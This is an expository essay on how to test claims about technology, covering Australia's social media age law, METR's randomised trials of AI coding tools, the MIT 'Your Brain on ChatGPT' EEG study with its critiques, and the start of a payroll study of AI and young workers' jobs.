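Because so many children are still online, the evaluators plan to compare those who lost their accounts with those who kept them. Stevic (2026), in *Impact of the Social Media Minimum Age Act on Australian young people*, names targeted maximum likelihood estimation as the main method. This method combines a model of which children lose access with a model of how wellbeing varies to adjust for measured differences between the two groups.

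The analysis cannot adjust for differences the researchers have not measured, and there could be many. A child who gave a true birth date is more likely to lose an account than one who lied, and honest children may have calmer homes or stricter parents. A 14-year-old who looks 17 may pass a face scan, and looking older than classmates could itself affect how a child feels. The baseline survey helps, because the researchers can compare changes in wellbeing instead of levels. But a child whose mood is already improving might decide to give up an account. Comparing children who lost accounts with those who kept them would then have the same problem as correlating wellbeing with hours of use.

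The school calendar can also distort simple comparisons before and after the law. The first survey took place towards the end of the Australian school year and early in the summer holidays, and the second during term. Children reported doing more homework in the second, and eSafety reasonably suggests the calendar as an explanation. Wellbeing may vary with the calendar too, and a seasonal dip could cancel out a small gain from the law. Teenagers who were already 16 offer a partial check, since the law does not apply to them. If wellbeing rose among 15-year-olds but not among 16-year-olds in the same months, the season would be an unlikely explanation. However, the two groups have friends in common, so the law may affect 16-year-olds indirectly. The comparison will also get harder with time, because by the last survey, in late 2027, everyone who was 14 or older at the start will be free to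 open an account.

Other teams are studying the same law, which reduces the dependence on any one design. In August, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) published *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, a plan for a four-wave study of young adolescents' mental health. This study will also depend on how many accounts the platforms remove. Uneven enforcement might provide the best evidence. If one platform began strict checks several months before another, and the two groups of users had not differed beforehand, researchers could predict which teenagers should improve first.

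The law might also work without removing many accounts. Fewer children now think that most people their age use social media, and the share who think that those without it are missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. One 10- to 12-year-old wrote that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". If Haidt is right that teenagers are caught in a collective trap, this change in perception alone might do some good, and it reaches children who never had an account. So far, however, it has had no visible effect on children's wellbeing.

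### The UK government's pilots

In 2026 the UK government tried a quicker approach while it consulted the public on restrictions of its own. It arranged for a few hundred teenagers to live with restrictions at home, such as blocked apps, a daily time limit or an overnight curfew, and for researchers to interview them and their parents about the experience.

Interviews like these are a good way to find out whether a restriction is workable. They may reveal that parents can't operate the controls, that a curfew cuts off a teenager who arranges shifts at work over Snapchat, or that everyone moves to a games console by the third evening. Each of these problems would show that an auxiliary assumption is false, and it is much cheaper to discover this in 50 homes than in a larger study of 36 year groups that took the assumption on trust. Interviews can also suggest explanations for survey results.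 In the Australian evaluation, one parent reported that a child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs". That could be one reason the share of parents who don't know about their child's social media use rose by ten points.

The pilots can't show whether the restrictions improve mental health. Families who volunteer to give up social media for a few weeks probably expect it to help, and they will tend to notice any benefit. Measuring wellbeing in a study this small would not help much either. If 75 teenagers tried a curfew and 75 carried on as usual, the 95 percent interval for the difference in their wellbeing would be about 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate. That is wide enough to include both no effect and twice the effect that Twenge and Haidt's correlations imply.

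Ministers could use the pilots to choose a curfew that families can live with, then wait for the results of the Bradford trial to learn whether a similar one does any good. Parents' gratitude would not be evidence that curfews reduce anxiety unless the government had said beforehand how many dissatisfied parents would count against that claim.

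## METR's trials of AI tools for programmers

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked programmers and outside experts to predict how much AI tools would speed up programming, and tested the predictions in a randomised trial. On average, each group predicted a large speedup, but the programmers took longer with AI than without it. METR began a second trial with newer tools a few months later. By then many programmers refused to work without AI, which left METR without a reliable comparison.

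### The forecasts and the result

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which involved 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, with equal odds for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

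Because METR randomised tasks instead of people, it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same person's work without it. The developers also defined the tasks before METR randomly assigned them, so they could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

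The developers' estimates implied that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. While the trial was still running, METR described it in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted an average cut of 39 percent and the machine-learning experts 38 percent, and none of the machine-learning experts expected a slowdown. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. Asked afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

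Becker and colleagues calculated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which adjusts for the task's difficulty. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19 percent increase gives a β of about 0.17. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. If AI made no difference, β would be 0, which is 2.2 standard errors from the estimate. If the developers' forecast of AI's effect were right, β would be −0.27, which is 5.7 standard errors away. The experts' forecasts are more than 8 standard errors away.

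The trial therefore refutes the forecasts much more firmly than it establishes a slowdown. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they came from only 16 people, so the real uncertainty may be larger. If the standard error were twice as large, the developers' forecast would still fail, but chance could easily explain the slowdown. METR (2025) considered emphasising the gap between expectation and result without saying whether AI sped developers up or slowed them down. That framing would have attracted less attention but better matched the strength of the evidence.

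The trial contradicted a narrow claim, that the AI tools of early 2025 would save experienced developers about a quarter of their time or more on short tasks in large projects they knew well. It also contradicted the common assumption that developers can tell from experience whether AI makes them faster. The second finding may matter more in the long run, because many later estimates rely on what developers report. According to Becker and colleagues, the trial does not show that AI fails to speed up most programmers or people in other jobs, that nobody could have used the same tools better, or that later models would not help these same developers.

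### Did METR fix the analysis in advance?

The paper mentions no preregistration or dated analysis plan. The forecasts partly make up for this, because they put numbers on record before anyone knew the result. But a forecast doesn't determine how researchers will calculate the result. METR had told the experts that it would compare the average time with AI to the average time without it. By that simple method, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI. The published figure of 19 percent comes from the equation above, which allows for the AI tasks happening to be a little harder. (Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest.)

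The adjustment was sensible and brought the result closer to the forecasts, so there is little reason to suspect that METR chose it to make the result more striking. Other methods of calculation also showed a slowdown, but choices like these could decide whether it is statistically significant. Other programmers had not yet reviewed some of the work when the trial ended, so METR had to estimate how long the final corrections would take. Under one of two deliberately extreme assumptions, the slowdown shrinks to 14 percent. If the standard error stayed similar, the confidence interval would then include zero.

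Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. Some concern auxiliary assumptions, such as that the developers reported their hours accurately and followed the rules. If either were false, the comparison would mean little. METR could check several such assumptions, partly because most developers had recorded their screens.

| Possible flaw | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
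| Developers misreported their time | Used the length of recordings instead | 25% slower, against 24% from self-reports on the same tasks |
| Developers used AI when they shouldn't have | Watched 54 recordings of tasks without AI | 3 violations |
| Developers were still learning the tools | Left out up to the first eight AI tasks per person | Similar slowdown |
| Developers failed to finish certain tasks | Kept only those who finished what they had committed to | 21% slower |
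| METR changed how it randomised early on | Left out the 25 tasks affected | 20% slower |

METR couldn't rule out every flaw in its trial. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so they may have done the ones without AI when they were fresh. Several said that being in a trial had led them to use AI when it didn't help. Developers wrote 47 percent more code per expected hour of work when they had AI. They may have been doing more within each task, but the difference could also be due to chance.

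The remaining explanations are about why AI might slow people down. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and recordings show that they spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up AI's output. They lost more time on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues suspected that AI also did poorly because the projects were large and it lacked knowledge the developers had never written down. These explanations are exploratory because, as Becker and colleagues warned, the trial was too small to test them by comparing subgroups.

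### The second trial

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR again randomised each task. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI now helped. The table compares METR's (2026) estimates with those from the first trial. Negative numbers mean developers were faster with AI.

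| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some people online took this as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, pointed out that METR's own announcement did not claim one. Both later intervals include zero. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some small and recently started. If large, old projects had caused the original slowdown, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the intervals overlap widely and the two groups differ in other ways.

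The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to be in the control group. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

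If developers hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI, the estimate applies only to the tasks they were willing to do that way. The comparison is still fair, because the remaining tasks are assigned at random. It is worse if developers drop a task after METR assigns it to be done without AI, as some did. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers mainly drop the hard tasks, the ones they finish without AI will be unusually easy, and AI will look less helpful than it is.

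Recording time had also become difficult. Many developers now used agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task largely on their own. These developers worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how much of their time the first task had taken.

### Is METR's explanation an ad hoc rescue?

METR concluded that its estimates probably understate how much AI helps. This conclusion suits anyone who already believes in a large gain, and it would be ad hoc if the disappointing estimates were the only reason to accept it. But METR had separate evidence, since developers told it that they were refusing or holding back tasks. Their reluctance shows only that they prefer working with AI, which doesn't mean it makes them faster. After the first trial, 69 percent of developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average, and some may have done so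 because they find the work easier that way.

If METR's explanation is right and developers can recognise the tasks on which AI helps most, then among the tasks they did submit, AI should also have saved more time where they expected it to. The first trial's data fit this prediction. The developers' forecasts were much too optimistic overall, but AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

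*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for the same pattern in the second trial. Across all developers, AI reduced task time by 6 percent. The reduction was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. This supports METR's explanation only weakly, because TFD chose a cut-off that tended to produce a large difference and did not estimate the uncertainty.

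TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the overall time saving to about 20 percent. The true figure could be higher if the missing tasks were unlike any in the trial, which is presumably the case for the task that would take 20 hours by hand.

Including the missing tasks could still raise the estimated saving only by a limited amount. If they make up a third of all the work, measured by how long it takes without AI, and AI does them instantly, the overall saving would be ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 100, or about 37 percent. If they make up half the work, the saving could reach 53 percent. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. Including them could therefore raise the saving from 6 percent to 20 or 30 percent, but not to the 67 percent that a threefold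 gain in speed would mean, unless the recorded times were also badly wrong.

METR could test the explanation directly by restoring the old pay. If developers then submitted the tasks they had been holding back and the estimate did not change, the explanation would fail. METR's plans included higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments.

### Estimates without a control group

METR has since tried cheaper methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. In one, it collected 5,305 session records from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR compared these estimates with the time its staff had spent and found that the staff had finished the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person.

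These figures are rough upper limits. They leave out work that people did without AI, such as meetings, and include work that nobody would have done by hand. METR checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human ones, and the model usually gave the longer time. An upper limit can contradict a claim that the gain is larger, but not a claim that AI gives no gain at all. Epoch AI, which also used language models to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI, warned that its figures too are an upper limit. METR has suggested checking its method against a randomised trial, which would show whether the estimates can be trusted but would again require a control group.

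METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference arises partly because AI leads people to take on tasks that used to take too long to be worthwhile, which METR (2026) discusses in a separate analysis. A researcher who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day is working much faster, but if the chart hardly matters, the day's work is not much more valuable. A prediction about AI and productivity therefore has to specify whether it means speed or value.

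The survey is a poor test of either. METR recruited whoever it could reach, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. A larger problem, which the first trial exposed, is that the survey could have produced the same answers if AI had slowed down every respondent while making the work feel quicker. METR acknowledges that it has little ability to check perceptions against reality. It examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and it judged the claims exaggerated in both cases.

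Respondents also predicted that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which could show that the forecast differs from what they later believe. METR (2026) applied the same standard to others when it gave little weight to a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers.

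Records of what companies produce do not depend on anyone's impressions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, comparing changes in work at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. Programmers wrote code more productively, but the firms' output of finished software did not rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, the bottleneck was review, because colleagues took longer to check the code and asked for more corrections.

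MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes the same pattern. The research review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which review times and bugs grew several times faster than individual output. A design like Chen and Stratton's can refute the claim that more code means proportionally more software, provided the firms would have followed similar paths without AI.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried in mid-2026 to work out a gain from the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used a standard economic formula:

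U = M^β

Here U is the gain in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code implies a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa, with whom others at METR disagree, lists three ways the estimate could be wrong: AI may write longer code for the same job, researchers may be producing code that is barely useful, or they may spend time on it because it is fun. The first trial provides some evidence of longer code, since developers added roughly 1.8 times as much per task when they had AI, though with wide uncertainty. If the same were true at Anthropic, the gain would fall to about 2. Anthropic could test these possibilities with its own records. Kwa also treats developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign of a large gain, which is risky because developers in one trial liked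 tools that slowed them down.

METR's most ambitious estimate, from November 2026, covers a whole company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period used for comparison as March 2024 to October 2025.

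The claim that progress has sped up is falsifiable, because the models might have kept improving at the old rate. METR's tentative claim that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration is much harder to test. METR is confident that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but it can't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without AI. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside critics can't check the reasoning in full.

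### How long the result lasts

The developers in the first trial did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, before agents were in wide use. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in 2024. Citing the 19 percent slowdown as evidence about AI in late 2026 means applying it to tools that METR did not test. By early 2026, METR thought that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year before. The later evidence also points to a gain, but METR does not appear to have published a newer randomised estimate of its size.

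The forecasts that people made in 2025 were about the tools of that time, so later improvements do not make them correct. But AI improves so quickly that when researchers publish a disappointing trial, believers in AI can object that it tested an old model. The objection was fair in METR's case, because Becker and colleagues had said before the second trial that later models might speed up these developers, and the estimate for those who returned did move in that direction. It would become an evasion if people repeated it after every trial without ever naming a model and the gain they expected from it.

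METR's tests of the models themselves face a related difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One remedy for trials with programmers would be to compare new AI tools with older ones. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept last year's version for half their tasks. Such a trial could not measure the whole benefit of AI, but it could refute a forecast that this year's tools save, say, another 20 percent of a developer's time. AI companies would have to keep the older models available, and forecasters would have to commit to a number before the trial began.

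## The MIT essay study of ChatGPT and later experiments

Many of METR's developers refused to work without AI. A common worry is that people who rely on AI to think for them will become worse at thinking for themselves. In June 2025, researchers led by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab released a study of essay writing that many readers took as confirming this. The researchers had taken many measurements of a few dozen people without stating beforehand what result would count against the worry. Other researchers have since run larger experiments on narrower questions.

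### Three essays with one tool and a fourth without it

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people aged 18 to 39, from five universities around Boston, to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, with 18 people in each group. In each of three sessions, everyone had 20 minutes to write an essay on a topic from the SAT, an American college entrance test. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of the writers' brains through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and interviewed the writers afterwards. Teachers and an AI program graded the essays.

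Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session. Nine had previously used ChatGPT and nine had written unaided, and the two groups now swapped conditions. Each person chose a topic they had already written about. The sessions took place over four months because of scheduling, but nobody had spent more than an hour writing with ChatGPT in the study before the swap.

The most striking result was that, in the first interviews, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. Only two unaided writers and three search-engine users failed. In the second session, when people knew the question was coming, four ChatGPT users failed, against two in each of the other groups. In the third it was six against two. With groups of 18, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in five.

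The first session is good evidence that people remember little of the wording of a text they did not compose, at least if they don't expect to be asked about it. The gap was smaller after more use, so the result is poor evidence of a harm that builds up.

### How the researchers arrived at "cognitive debt"

For each pair of electrodes, the researchers estimated how well the signal at one predicted the signal at the other a moment later. They called this connectivity and calculated it separately for slow and fast brain waves. In the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second), 79 connections were significantly stronger in the unaided group and 42 in the ChatGPT group. The unaided group had a similar majority of the stronger connections in the slower theta and delta bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted the stronger connectivity as a sign that unaided writers were drawing more on memory, planning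 and attention.

That would show only that writing with ChatGPT takes less effort. "Cognitive debt" is a claim about what happens later. The metaphor comes from software, where Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 for the extra work that releasing immature code creates later, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts. Kosmyna and colleagues defined cognitive debt as repeated reliance on AI replacing the effort that independent thinking requires. They listed its long-term harms as less critical inquiry, less creativity and more vulnerability to manipulation, but they did not follow any of these over the long term.

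The study's evidence for cognitive debt came mainly from the nine people who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided in the fourth session. Their alpha and beta connectivity was weaker than the unaided group's had been by its second or third session. But the unaided group had already practised by then, while these nine were writing unaided for the first time in the study. Their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's in its first session. This doesn't show that ChatGPT helped them, because they were also used to the headset and knew the topic, but it isn't what one would expect if they had built up a debt.

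The researchers also found that these nine reused phrases and ideas from essays written with ChatGPT. One of the phrases was "before speaking", which is hard to avoid in an essay about whether to think before you speak. Teachers gave their essays high marks overall but low marks for uniqueness on two topics. Kosmyna and colleagues called the finding about repeated ideas preliminary and said it needed a larger sample.

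### Which brain activity would have counted against the claim?

The researchers set out to answer four open questions, such as how brain activity differs between the three ways of writing. They named no expected pattern and no failure condition, and their account of the methods mentions no preregistration. That is normal for an exploratory study. It becomes a problem when the results turn into support for a claim, because they had an explanation ready for almost any pattern:

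- Connectivity fell in the ChatGPT group from session to session. They suggested that the users' brains had become more efficient with practice, but also cited the fall as a sign of less engagement.
- It also fell in some bands in the unaided group's third session, which they put down to fatigue or diminishing returns.
- When unaided writers switched to ChatGPT, their connectivity was higher than the ChatGPT group's had ever been. The researchers suggested that combining AI's text with one's own ideas is demanding.
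- Among those who lost ChatGPT, alpha connectivity was low, supposedly because they had relied on AI. Delta connectivity was as high as in practised unaided writers, supposedly because they were compensating for its absence.

Each explanation is plausible, but together they allow both high and low connectivity to be signs of past reliance on AI, much as Adler's theory could explain both men at the water's edge. The researchers could have avoided this by predicting, for example, that people who had used ChatGPT would show weaker theta connectivity in their first unaided essay than newcomers did in theirs. A result at or above the newcomers' level would then have counted as evidence against a debt.

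The researchers also had many results to choose from. 32 electrodes give 992 directed connections between pairs of electrodes. With seven frequency bands and three pairs of groups, that makes about 21,000 comparisons for the first three sessions alone. If the groups did not differ and the researchers made no correction for multiple comparisons, about 1,000 of these would be significant at the 5 percent level, or about 50 per band for each pair of groups. The ChatGPT and unaided groups differed significantly on 121 alpha connections, which is more than 50. But neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same signals, so false positives would come in clusters, and 121 is weaker evidence than the comparison with 50 suggests.

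Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons with the false discovery rate, a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If they applied it at 5 percent to all the comparisons together, only about one reported connection in twenty should be false, so the BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* is too harsh when it objects that the method still guarantees a great many false positives. But Kosmyna and colleagues did not explain which comparisons they corrected together, so this estimate may not apply.

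The researchers also made choices about how to measure connectivity. They tried analysing the signal in windows from half a second to a minute long. They considered a measure that combines all frequencies, but rejected it because they wanted separate bands "to better demonstrate the differences between the different groups". Choosing the measure that shows a difference most clearly is reasonable in exploratory research, but they then needed new participants to test whether the difference is real.

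### The commentary by Stanković and colleagues

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), psychologists in Vienna and Dresden, published a polite but severe commentary on the study. They calculated that this design would need about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, and about 100 people would be enough for the more usual 80 percent. With the study's 54 participants, the chance was about 50 percent. They also noted that some comparisons of essays on a single topic used only two to four essays per group. The small samples are a serious problem for the findings on brain signals and on the nine people who lost access to ChatGPT, but they do not account for the quotation result in the first session, where the gap was very large.

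Their second complaint was that other researchers could not reproduce the analysis from the description. For instance, 55 people finished the study, but the results cover 54. Kosmyna and colleagues dropped one, apparently to keep the groups equal, but did not explain how they chose whom. They also did not describe how they judged whether a quotation was correct. They asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would test understanding better than reciting a sentence, but did not report how well participants did.

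Stanković and colleagues asked how the researchers had selected and corrected their tests in the EEG analysis. They also noted that a "significant connection" in this analysis is one that is stronger in one group than in another. Counting these connections shows how often each group had the stronger connection, but not how active anyone's brain was. Lower connectivity might reflect attention, strategy or motivation. In the beta band, they counted more significant connections in favor of the ChatGPT group than the unaided group.

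The most damaging problem is that the paper seems to report the fourth session's results inconsistently. In the discussion, Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that seven of the nine people who lost ChatGPT could not quote anything, compared with one of the nine who gained it. They presented this as evidence that early reliance on AI had impaired memory. The figures appear to be reversed in the results section, where the people now using ChatGPT had trouble quoting and seven of the nine who had lost it quoted correctly. If the results section is right, people recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves, which contradicts the debt claim. But the labels in that section are so confusing that either version could be wrong, and only the interview data could show which.

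Stanković and colleagues also noticed that the search-engine group could quote as well as the unaided group. If handing work to a tool creates a debt, search should have created some. A defender could answer that only tools that write the text create debt. That revision is reasonable and testable, but narrower than a claim about relying on external tools in general.

The MIT researchers later softened part of their conclusion. In the original abstract, they described "a likely decrease in learning skills". On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they wrote instead of a need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills" and noted that all conclusions should be treated as preliminary. They kept the statement that ChatGPT users did worse "at all levels", including scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the high marks in the fourth session.

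### What the researchers claimed and what others made of it

Much of the criticism applies to the news coverage rather than the study. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes a wave of headlines announcing that ChatGPT makes people dumber. The study could not have shown that because, as Peter Attia MD's *ai and cognition* explains, it measured how much thinking people did during a task rather than how much they are capable of.

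Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked journalists to avoid the words "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", and phrases such as "LLMs make you stop thinking" and "terrifying findings". They said they had not used this vocabulary in the paper.

The researchers also went beyond the evidence. The paper's subtitle refers to the "accumulation of cognitive debt", and one of its headings is "Cognitive 'Deficiency'". Kosmyna told Time magazine that the team had released the study before peer review for fear that a policymaker would soon propose "GPT kindergarten", adding that "developing brains are at the highest risk", according to *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025). The study included nobody under 18. Chow wrote in Time that the paper suggested AI could harm learning, especially for younger users. This was a fair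 summary of what the abstract said about learning, but the data gave no basis for the claim about younger users.

Some researchers have since cited the study as though it had tested a hypothesis. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, defines cognitive debt as a measurable erosion of recall and comprehension and describes it as "demonstrated experimentally" for writing. *Prober.ai* (2026) states that the reduced brain activity persisted even when participants were told to use AI as a "thinking partner", but the study's protocol describes no such instruction. Errors like these can make an exploratory finding look better established with each citation.

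### Taking the help away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the narrower claim that people who have just used AI do worse and give up more easily when they lose access to it. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants could use a chatbot that already had the answers to the problems they were working on, and the rest worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, both groups were given three more problems to solve without help. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

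| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help: after AI / control | Skipped: after AI / control | Effect on solving, in standard deviations (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

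The first experiment had a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledged. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but one group could use AI on those problems. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the remaining controls were better at fractions to begin with. If the excluded people would have solved one test problem in five, including them would shrink the gap from 17 percentage points to about 4.

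In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone used AI, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solving fell to 6 points, or roughly one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. That gap was still statistically significant, but the gap in skipping was not (p = 0.24). The main text mentions no preregistration, but the first experiment had in effect fixed the predictions for the second, which used the same measures. Only the prediction about solving passed.

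Liu and colleagues suggested that the loss of persistence was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who mainly asked for answers. These people skipped more problems than the controls, but they had chosen how to use the chatbot. The 37 people who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89 percent of the test problems, against 77 percent in the control group. AI use can't explain that difference, because neither group had used it. Stronger solvers probably left the chatbot alone, which would make those who relied on it look worse by comparison. The researchers warned that this analysis might not show cause and effect. They could test their explanation by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

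The reading experiment again found a difference in skipping, so the claim about persistence has some support, though less than the paper's title implies. The evidence on performance is better, since all three experiments found a difference in the same direction, but it does not show that anyone lost an ability. The controls had spent the session practising, while many AI users had not, and in both fraction experiments one of the three test problems was identical to an earlier one. Adding a third group with a printed answer key would test whether AI has any effect beyond letting people skip the practice.

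These experiments also can't show whether people check AI's answers while using it, because the chatbot had the correct solutions. Researchers could test that by secretly making a chatbot give wrong answers to some problems. If people solved those problems as often as a control group without AI, that would count against the claim that they accept its answers unchecked. The test wouldn't measure how well people reason after losing access to the chatbot.

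### The claim that nobody has tested

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking AI away, and they say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The long-term harms included in the definition of cognitive debt would take months or years to appear. The closest evidence comes from schools. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed to guide students partly avoided this problem. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI can solve, and did worse on later supervised questions. This analysis did not use random assignment, so other changes in those years could be partly responsible. Both studies also concern students who may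 never have learned a skill, not adults who lost one they had.

The MIT study is still useful as a source of hypotheses. The most practical is that it matters whether students write unaided before or after they use AI. People who had started by writing unaided asked ChatGPT for information about three times as often when they later used it, and the researchers suggested that students should make their own attempt before turning to AI. This is only a hint, because it comes from nine self-selected people, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign students to write with AI for a term, without it, or unaided first and with AI later. Six weeks after the term, everyone would write an unaided essay on a new topic, and teachers who did not know which group each student had been in would mark it.

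If students who had used AI all term did at least 0.20 standard deviations worse than those who had not, that would be good evidence of lasting harm, but it would not show whether they had lost a skill or failed to develop one. Also testing the students before the term would help distinguish between these. If there were no real difference, about 430 students per group would usually be enough to rule out a shortfall that large, as in the sleep trial.

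## The payroll study of AI and young workers' jobs

Economists can't give AI to a random half of a country's employers and keep it from the rest, so they have to study its effect on jobs using records of a period in which many other things changed too. Their claims are still open to refutation if they imply something that would probably be false under a rival explanation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of young Americans has weakened in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. The three Stanford University economists first published the study in August 2025 and have revised it twice. Economists at Google accept that young workers are struggling but attribute this to interest rates.

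### Comparing young workers by occupation

ADP, a payroll company, serves firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular occupations.

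Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and divided them into five groups, using scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The most exposed group includes accountants, customer service staff and software developers, and the least exposed includes health aides. The scores estimate what AI could do, so the study relies on the auxiliary assumption that employers use AI more in occupations with high scores.

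Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The researchers' main figure follows from these two:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19
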